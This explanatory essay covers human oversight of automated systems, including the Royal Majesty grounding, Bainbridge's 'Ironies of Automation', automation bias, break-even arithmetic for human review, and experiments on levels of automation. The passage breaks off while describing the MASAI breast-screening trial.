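# Human oversight of automated systems: how people who check machines lose the ability to check them, and how to keep it

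## What a human overseer is for, and why the job undermines itself

A human overseer monitors an automated system while it does a task and intervenes when it is wrong or unsafe. Pilots oversee autopilots, radiologists oversee software that marks suspect regions on a scan, caseworkers oversee programs that decide benefit claims, and programmers oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps of a job on their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

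Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined this job since the 1940s. They have repeatedly found that doing it weakens the attention, knowledge and skill it requires. An accident at sea in 1995 shows how this can happen to experienced people in clear weather.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next night, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

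The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using GPS positions. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver lost the satellites because its antenna cable had separated from its connector. The cable ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but investigators could not establish what had pulled it apart. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current. The wind was from the east-northeast, and over the following hours the ship drifted off its track to the west-southwest.

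The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR", shown in small characters on a display about three inches high in the chart room behind the officers' console. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected it. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag, and nothing changed on the main console.

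The autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position, compared it with the GPS position, and sounded an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This check compared two different methods only while the GPS antenna was working. Without the antenna, the GPS receiver also used dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed instrument, so the two positions were bound to agree and the alarm could not go off. The hourly chart plots that the master required were not an independent check either, because the officers took the ship's position from the GPS.

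A Loran-C receiver next to the GPS independently fixed the ship's position from radio stations on land, and it showed the right place after the grounding. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they had compared the two instruments from time to time. The second officer testified that he had not, because he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the instruments, since regular comparison should have exposed the growing gap between their positions.

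On the last evening there was plenty of other evidence that the ship was off course. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't see it because of glare, but the GPS and the radar map showed the ship on track, so he assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered off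 course and he switched to manual steering, but five minutes later the ship ran aground.

The NTSB faulted the officer who misinformed his captain, but its finding of probable cause also named the watch officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, and the design of the bridge system and its procedures. The master and all three watch officers had never before served on a ship with an integrated bridge, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job. STN Atlas had foreseen the problem in its manual, which describes the navigator as an overseer who might lose interest "in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

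How much the equipment's good record contributed is less clear. The investigators wrote only that the officers "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS made a second source unnecessary. One accident is not enough evidence to separate the effect of that habit from the effects of limited training and a badly placed display.

### What oversight is supposed to achieve

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. This definition fits an autopilot as well as a language model. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity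 of harm, so a person who signs every decision without reducing either is not overseeing effectively.

Human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. In handover, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and machine together make better decisions than either would alone, which requires the person to correct the machine when it is wrong without overriding it when it is right.

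All three failed aboard the Royal Majesty. The handover at 22:20 transferred only the steering, because the second officer took the helm without knowing where he was. Error detection required someone to compare the Loran-C with the GPS. Synergy would have meant combining a precise instrument with lookouts who could see red lights that did not belong there.

People can also oversee a system without watching it minute by minute. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people check single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns over many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one report is doing real-time oversight, and an engineer who notices that the software's accuracy has drifted over several months is doing systemic oversight. The cruise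 line could have done much of the systemic kind from an office.

An overseer can fail by letting a wrong output stand or by changing a right one. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer notices, or corrects where correction is possible. A false override is a change that replaces a right output with a wrong one. People who set up oversight tend to think about missed errors and forget false overrides, which can cancel the whole benefit of oversight.

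Take an invented case. Software reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A radiologist corrects 30 of the 50 wrong readings but also spoils 40 of the right ones. Without her there would have been 50 errors, and with her there are 60. In general, if *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects and *f* the share of its right outputs that the overseer spoils, checking lowers the number of errors only when

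*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, the overseer can spoil up to about 3.2% of the right outputs before doing more harm than good. If the error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.6%. The formula counts all errors alike, which they rarely are (a missed haemorrhage is much worse than an unnecessary second scan), so a designer has to weight them. Even with weighting, the limit on mistaken corrections falls as the machine improves.

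### Bainbridge's argument

Twelve years before the grounding, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why overseers would end up in this position. Her five-page paper dealt mainly with process plants, with examples from flight decks. Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, published a tribute in 2017 that reused her title. He wrote that the background to her paper was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to remove human error. He found about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by late 2016, and he judged the problems it described still unresolved.

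Her argument mixes claims about people, which experiments could refute, with inferences that follow if those claims are true. It helps to separate the two.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is close to true by definition. Bainbridge adds, cautiously, that these remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection with little support for the person doing them. This is an empirical claim about design practice and does not follow from the first point. The operator is typically left to monitor the machine and take over from it.

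Taking over by hand needs manual skill, and manual skill decays without use. The studies she cited support a narrower claim, that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it oscillate around the target. She simply asserted that a practised operator who only monitors will slide back towards the novice's performance, and later researchers have had to test this. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it is usually called deskilling. It follows that disuse leaves operators with less skill when they need more than usual, because they take over when something has gone wrong.

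Knowledge is the next difficulty. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a strategy, which takes a working understanding of the process. Bainbridge held that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that this kind of knowledge forms only through acting and seeing what happens. Both are empirical claims. For the former she offered no study, just an invitation to think of a school subject one has passed an examination in and never thought about since. If she was right, the first generation of overseers will do tolerably well, because they once ran the process by hand and can live off that. Their successors cannot. (Deskilling would be the wrong word for them, as they never had the skill to lose.)

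Even a skilled and knowledgeable person needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the system, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She inferred that an overseer who must act at once acts on minimal information. The second officer had five minutes. When people perform worse at takeover because they have been watching the task instead of doing it, researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

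Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge relied on wartime and postwar vigilance experiments, in which people watching for rare events could not pay effective attention for much more than half an hour. She also doubted the standard remedy, making operators keep a log, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty's chart are a good example.

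In her last and most quoted step, Bainbridge argues from logic that the operator's task is impossible. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job well. If it follows fully specified rules, it applies them faster and to more variables than a person can follow, so nobody can check in real time that it is applying them correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor basis for rejecting the computer's decisions.

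Calling the overseer's task impossible assumes that judging an answer takes the same ability as producing it. The second officer could not have computed a satellite fix in his head, but he could have read the Loran-C, widened the range of his radar from 6 to 12 miles, or asked what the red lights were. A person with independent evidence can catch the errors of a machine that is far better than they are at the task. Where no such evidence exists, or where gathering it takes longer than the decision allows, Bainbridge's conclusion stands, however diligent the overseer is.

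She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

Automation complacency and automation bias are often used as synonyms, but they are different failures of oversight. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that the overseer misses some failures or notices them late. An officer who stops comparing the GPS with the Loran-C because the two have always agreed is complacent, however he feels. Automation bias means giving the machine's advice, or its silence, more weight than the other available evidence warrants. An officer who hears the lookouts report strange red lights and still trusts the map shows automation bias, because he has contrary evidence and discounts it.

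The remedy depends on this distinction. Someone who never looks needs a reason and the time to do so, while someone who looks and is not persuaded may need the contrary evidence in a form as convincing as a crisp moving map.

Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the machine did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a crew suspects nothing because no alarm sounds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because the software marked a bleed that is not there. The type of error does not show why the person made it. A doctor who acts on a false mark may not have looked at the image, or may have looked, seen nothing and deferred to the software, and the patient's record would be the same in both cases.

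The Royal Majesty's officers had also experienced poor GPS reception before. "SOL" and "DR" had appeared on the GPS display, and the autopilot's loud position alarm had usually sounded as well. The NTSB thought that the crew had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of the display, which was the primary indicator. On this voyage, the display changed but the alarm did not sound.

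### The questions a designer meets

Anyone setting up oversight first has to establish whether a person can tell a right output from a wrong one in the time available, using evidence that does not come from the same machine. If not, the overseer will be responsible for output they cannot check. If so, the designer then has to decide which parts of the work the machine should do and which the person should keep, because that choice determines how much the person will still know when their judgment is needed.

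The next questions are about the conditions under which people check. What will hold the overseer's attention when the machine is right nearly every time? Should the overseer see the machine's recommendation before or after forming a view? Which reasons, confidence measures and evidence make an output quicker to check, and which only make it more convincing? A system that runs continuously needs displays and alarms that make its failures obvious. And if an AI agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, which ones should a person see?

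The designer also has to work out how overseers can keep up, over the years, the skills and knowledge that their daily work no longer exercises, and whether they have the time and authority to say no. Finally, the designer has to test whether these arrangements work before an accident happens. If the cruise line had deliberately disconnected the antenna during a quiet period at sea, it would have learned that the position alarm stayed silent, and whether anyone on the bridge noticed.

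## Deciding whether a person can check the output at all

Suppose a hospital runs software on every head CT scan from its emergency department. The software marks regions that may be bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist confirms or changes the result. Gaube and colleagues use a similar case and list the preconditions for a real check. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. She must also be able to intervene, and intervention must still be feasible by then.

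The radiologist has the scan itself, which shows the blood whether or not the software marked it. If her screen showed only the probability, she would have nothing to compare it with. Even with the scan, she has to notice a thin bleed among dozens of image slices, perhaps while a mark elsewhere draws her eye. Then she has to distinguish it from calcium, which also looks bright on a CT scan. She also needs the authority to change the report.

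Now suppose the hospital also lets the software sort the queue, so that scans it marks as clear wait until the evening. The radiologist finds a bleed the software missed, but a doctor gave the patient a blood thinner six hours earlier. The radiologist has the same eyesight, training and authority as before, but her check came too late to prevent the treatment.

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to tell when she should. A radiologist too exhausted to direct her attention lacks self-control, and one who only wants to empty the queue lacks fitting intentions. How much knowledge and power an overseer needs depends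 on the setting.

These conditions may affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. They also felt less knowledgeable, though this doesn't show that they knew less.

For some outputs, even a well-placed overseer has nothing to check against. If the software predicted that a patient had a 12% chance of a stroke within a year, no image taken today could show that 12% was wrong. The radiologist could compare this with her own prediction, but that would be a second opinion, only as good as her ability to predict strokes.

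### When review removes more errors than it adds

An overseer can meet all these conditions reasonably well and still make the results worse. Whether she does depends, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scans, on the machine's error rate *e*, her detection rate *d* and her false override rate *f*. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which works out as

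*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*).

An overseer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of right outputs has a break-even point of 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. If the machine is wrong less often than that, her review adds errors. For 10,000 cases, the numbers are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she leaves | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
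| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 204 |

When the machine's error rate is 1%, her review adds more errors than it removes, however many she catches. Even if she caught all 100 errors, she would add 198 by overriding correct outputs. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches her false override rate.

Weighting errors by the harm they do moves the break-even point. If an uncorrected machine error does *k* times as much harm as a correct output changed to a wrong one, the break-even point becomes *f* / (*kd* + *f*). With *k* = 10, it falls from 3.2% to about 0.33%, so reviewing the machine with a 1% error rate is worthwhile again. For that machine, review is worthwhile at any *k* above 3.3.

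A high *k* is appropriate for the hospital if the radiologist's false overrides mostly send healthy patients for a second scan. But she may also delete a correct mark, which leaves a bleeding patient untreated, just as a software miss would. The designer therefore has to estimate the two kinds of false override separately, and should also count the radiologist's time, which other patients need.

The table holds *d* and *f* fixed while the machine improves, though in practice both may change. The errors that remain in a better machine may be harder for people to see, and an overseer who rarely meets an error may look less carefully. Either would lower *d* and make review less useful. But people may also override a machine less as they come to trust it, which would lower *f*. An organisation has to measure both rates on its own cases to find out which effect is larger. The arithmetic also assumes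 that each case has one right answer, which is reasonable for a haemorrhage and much less so for a decision about bail.

### What experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, which is close to an overseer's position.

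People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of the tasks compared here:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
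|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in each task, hotel reviews and birds. With people involved, errors rose to 31 for the hotel reviews and fell to 10 for the birds. A high machine error rate is therefore not enough to justify human review, because in the hotel review task people introduced more errors than they corrected.

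Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They didn't test this, but it fits Bainbridge's doubt that people can judge a machine that outperforms them. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, so people were checking by doing the task again. Someone with separate evidence, like a ship's officer with a Loran-C receiver, can check better than someone who only repeats the task, and these averages are weak evidence about how well they do it.

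The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero. Overseers mostly choose from fixed options, since they accept or reject an output. Results also varied widely between experiments, so I would not expect the average to predict what happens in any one hospital.

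In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied people who had very little information with which to check a model. They trained the model on US court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. They asked 554 online workers to estimate that risk for 25 defendants each, and showed the model's score to only some of the workers. The workers read short profiles containing the five facts the model used, such as age and number of prior arrests, plus the defendant's race and gender.

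Each estimate earned one minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, so a perfect estimate would earn 1. People averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone averaged 0.807. The false positive rate, counting defendants wrongly rated as likely to break the terms of their release, was 17.7% for people alone, 14.8% for people with the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

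Neither the workers nor the model did this task well. About 30% of the released defendants in the records broke the terms of their release. If the share was the same in the sample, a worker who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average worker earned with the model's help.

The workers also couldn't tell how well they were doing. More confident workers did worse, and workers' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they had seen. When they departed from the score, they tended to respond to facts already included in it, such as prior arrests. Black defendants had more of these on average, and workers raised the risk above the score in 30.0% of predictions about them, compared with 22.0% for white defendants.

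These participants were not judges, who hear from lawyers and can question the defendant. A second experiment, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also used online workers. It varied how they saw the score and included a control group that did not see it. Across all the pretrial groups, people averaged 0.768, compared with 0.803 for the score. Most ways of showing the score led to better predictions than people made unaided, but none led people to match their reliance on the score to its accuracy.

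More recent evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The other experiments can't show whether adding a person improved on the machine's performance. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage, so the data may well contain errors. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems tested were probably less capable than current ones.

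### What average accuracy leaves out

One reply is that people are there for more than accuracy. A defendant may accept a decision from a judge who listened to him and reject the same decision from a program. A caseworker may know that a claimant missed an appointment because the local bus stopped running. A person may also recognise a situation that nobody foresaw when the machine was built.

Green and Chen make part of this case themselves. In their second paper, they write that procedural justice requires decisions to be fair, consistent, correctable and ethical as well as accurate, and that algorithms adapt poorly to new or marginal circumstances. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), they add that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so a more accurate prediction of risk does not necessarily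 lead to a better decision.

Kentucky shows how hard it can be to tell a mistaken override from a legitimate one. From 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk score in every pretrial decision. According to research that Green and Chen summarise, the score recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants, but the share released that way rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its earlier level. Release rates alone can't show why, since judges could have been weighing factors the score left out or could have feared being blamed if someone they released committed a crime.

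The reply is strongest for unforeseen cases, because the experiments barely tested them. Green and Chen, for example, drew their defendants from the same court records they had used to build the model. In the table above, reviewing a machine with a 1% error rate adds 138 errors in 10,000 cases. If those cases include one disaster that would do more harm than 138 ordinary errors, and the overseer would certainly prevent it, review is worth having. If she has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, the disaster would have to do more harm than 1,380 ordinary errors.

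So the reply doesn't remove the need to show that the person can do the job. Local knowledge helps only if the overseer has it and has time to apply it. As for legitimacy, Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and she may well be right. But if the person can't recognise or prevent a failure, the public accepts the system because of a false belief about what that person does.

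### What to do when a person cannot check

Some of the alternatives still use people without relying on them to catch each error as it happens. Bainbridge chose between the alternatives based on how quickly a failure unfolds and how easily the process can stop. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted the machine to do it automatically, which isn't an option for an aircraft in flight. A benefits program could similarly hold any claim that falls outside its rules, but that may not be safe for a claimant who needs the money for rent.

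An operator can shut down a process if it can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator, provided the designers understand every category of failure well enough to train for it. If the response needs more actions than a person can make in the time available, some of them have to be automated.

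Bainbridge held that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She gave the pressurised water reactor as an example. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that the process should not be built. Having an attentive expert doesn't change this, because the expert can't learn anything useful before the failure starts and has no time to do so afterwards.

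A second, independent method can also check the first. If two programs that answer yes or no are each wrong in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, then in 10,000 cases they will both be wrong about 25 times and disagree about 950 times. Exactly one of them is wrong in every disagreement. A person who reviews only the disagreements reads about 950 cases instead of 10,000, and each program is wrong in about half of them, far above the 3.2% break-even point.

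This depends on the errors being independent, and the errors in the Royal Majesty's two position estimates were not. A second AI model from another company may not be independent enough either. Vaccaro and colleagues audited their own pipeline with a model from a different family, and warn that such models may still make similar errors.

People can also review results in aggregate. Nobody can show that a 30% risk score was wrong for one defendant, but if 500 of 1,000 released defendants with that score break the terms of their release, the model is clearly wrong. Gaube and colleagues say people can also monitor fairness between groups over many decisions. Aggregate review prevents future harm but comes too late for the people in the sample, so it suits errors that are individually tolerable or reversible. It also requires known outcomes, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept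 in jail would have come back for trial.

Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI models, and suggest that such systems may also need guardrails in place before deployment. If neither a person nor any of these alternatives can keep the harm within acceptable limits, the organisation should not deploy the system for that task. A law that requires human oversight doesn't change this, because assigning someone to watch the system gives them no way to check it.

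## Dividing the work between person and machine

Even where a person can check a machine's output, the designer has to decide how much of the underlying work that person should do. A radiologist who has read the whole scan knows more about the patient than one who has only approved a line of text from the software, and she will need that knowledge if the software fails. But the software can't speed up the steps she does herself.

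### Levels and stages

Researchers use two scales to describe a division of work. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the first in a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea machines. Its best-known version has ten levels, ranked by how much the machine decides without the person. At the lowest level the person does everything. At the next three levels, in turn, the machine lists the options, narrows them to a few, and recommends one. At the fifth it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes the choice in time. At the seventh through ninth it acts first and may or may not tell the person afterward, and at the tenth it acts without any human involvement.

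This scale describes a single decision, but a machine can also do the work that comes before and after one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore distinguished four stages in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each. Take an emergency patient who is on a blood thinner and may have a bleed in the brain:

| Stage | Low level | High level |
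|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software outlines suspicious regions on the full scan | Software shows only the slices it rates as suspicious |
| Analysing it | Software lists what a bright spot could be, such as blood or calcium | Software reports a haemorrhage |
| Choosing an action | Software lists possible treatments | Software selects a drug to reverse the blood thinner |
| Carrying it out | A pump is ready, and the doctor starts it | The pump gives the drug by itself |

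The hospital could let the software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the other way round.

The degree of automation combines the two scales. It rises when the machine covers more stages or later ones, or goes further within one. It is only a ranking, and some systems don't fit into it. For example, one program might report a single firm diagnosis and stop, while another lists several diagnoses and then several treatments. The first goes further in analysis, but the second reaches a later stage, and nobody has a way to decide which is more automated.

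Some practitioners have stopped using levels of automation. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that don't fit an ordered set of levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The four stages are still a good checklist of what a machine does, even if the levels rank automation poorly.

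### Taking over after the machine fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether the level of automation affects how well people take over when it fails. They gave students a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. They varied how much control the students kept, then made the system fail. Students with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control students had kept, and was smaller at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that the students had shifted from working out answers to passively receiving them.

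*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from a weapons-targeting experiment. With full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. With partial automation, the computer still found and identified the target, but the pilot released the weapon. The pilots also did a separate monitoring task, always by hand, and they responded faster on it with partial automation than with full automation. But their tracking of a moving target was worst when they did all the work by hand.

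The general claim behind such experiments is that more automation improves routine work and makes failures worse. Its supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA").

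Few of the 18 experiments came with effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. It is 1 if the more automated condition scored higher in every pair and −1 if it scored lower in every pair. The averages were:

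| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

The tau averages measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how much harm a failure did. If an experiment compares two systems and people take over significantly later with the more automated one, tau is −1 whether the delay is half a second or half a minute. An average of −0.337 therefore doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. To judge whether the routine gain is worth the loss, a designer also needs to know how often the machine fails and how much harm each failure does.

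The experimenters set the degree of automation themselves, so these correlations can reasonably be read as effects of automation. It is less certain that people take over badly *because* they have lost awareness. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls the loss of awareness a weak effect and acknowledges that it may not cause the poor performance it correlates with.

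The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values, from 0.031 to about 0.06 for performance after failure and from 0.049 to about 0.10 for awareness, so neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley's own study with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. But awareness rose with the degree of automation (tau 0.597), and so did workload.

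The meta-analysis suggested that automation becomes risky when it goes beyond analysing information to choosing an action. A threshold like this would be the most useful result for a designer. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of it, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. A plausible explanation is that people remember a situation better if they have had to choose what to do about it.

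But there is very little evidence for using this boundary as a design rule. The researchers looked for it after they had the results, and only two of the six experiments measured how well people worked by hand after a failure. Those two experiments gave values of −0.816 and −1, and both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robot arm by hand, by hand with a line on the screen showing the right path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials without a fault, they did a seventh in which wrong coordinates led the arm into a table. The autopilot had given the best performance in routine trials but gave the worst on the seventh. The line on its own had helped in routine trials and did little harm when it was wrong. This fits the suspected boundary but doesn't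 independently confirm it, because the experiment was one of the 18.

### Whether professionals show the same effect

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no relation to the degree of automation. In routine work, airline pilots did better with more automation, military personnel did worse, and the other two experiments found no relation. So the evidence that more automation makes takeover worse came almost entirely from people who had learned the task for the experiment.

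Jamieson and Skraaning then used data from licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. According to Wickens and colleagues, crews tested a plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close during the test, crews with more automation handled it no worse than the others, and they scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded in 2019 that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

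Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed but the support system had not. Crews ought to deal with faults better when an aid designed to help them keeps working. Testing the lumberjack effect would require the aid itself to disappear or suggest a wrong step. They also objected that the awareness measure asked which readings mattered, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

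They added that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study had not measured routine performance. The crews' own ratings of how out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

The first objection is right, so the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But the study is still relevant to oversight, because plant operators also have to deal with faults in the plant while their software is working normally. In that situation, more automation did no harm that the study could detect. The objection about small numbers is also fair, though it applies at least as much to a boundary based on two experiments.

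A later experiment described in Wickens's 2021 talk did make the aid fail. Its 48 participants had experience of air traffic control, and software advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Participants resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the advice was right, but the drop was much smaller for those who could also see the aircraft's altitudes on a separate display. So a designer may be able to keep a high degree of automation if the person can still see the data behind the advice. The experiment didn't test what happens when a less automated aid fails, and Wickens acknowledged that the full comparison remained to be done.

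For now, there is some reason to let overseers keep choosing the actions if they may have to take over by hand, especially where a failed takeover would be disastrous. The takeover results are much less relevant to a radiologist who checks finished reports, because she has to notice when a report is wrong and never takes over a task in progress.

### Switching control back and forth

The division of work can also change over time. The machine might hand back control at intervals so that the person stays familiar with the task. Or it might take on more work when she is overloaded and give some back when she has time, which researchers call adaptive automation.

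*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested switching between manual control and automation on a fixed schedule. Thirty people controlled a simulation while also watching a gauge, with one of five levels of automation running for between 0% and 100% of the time. The schedule changed their workload and how well they watched the gauge, but had little effect on their situation awareness or their performance in the main task. The level of automation mattered more for both. This suggests that a designer who wants to preserve awareness should consider what the machine does before considering how often it runs. However, this is only one experiment, and its schedule did not adjust to how busy people were.

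A system that responds when someone is overloaded needs a reliable way to detect overload. It also takes work away from her when she has least attention to spare for the change, and later returns a task she hasn't been following. None of the Royal Majesty's officers reacted when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. Letting the person decide when to switch avoids some of this, because she knows who is doing what, but it gives her one more decision when she is already busy.

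### Letting the machine sort the cases

A machine can also divide the work case by case, sending some cases to a person and handling others alone, or giving risky cases to two people and the rest to one. The largest test is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of that help.

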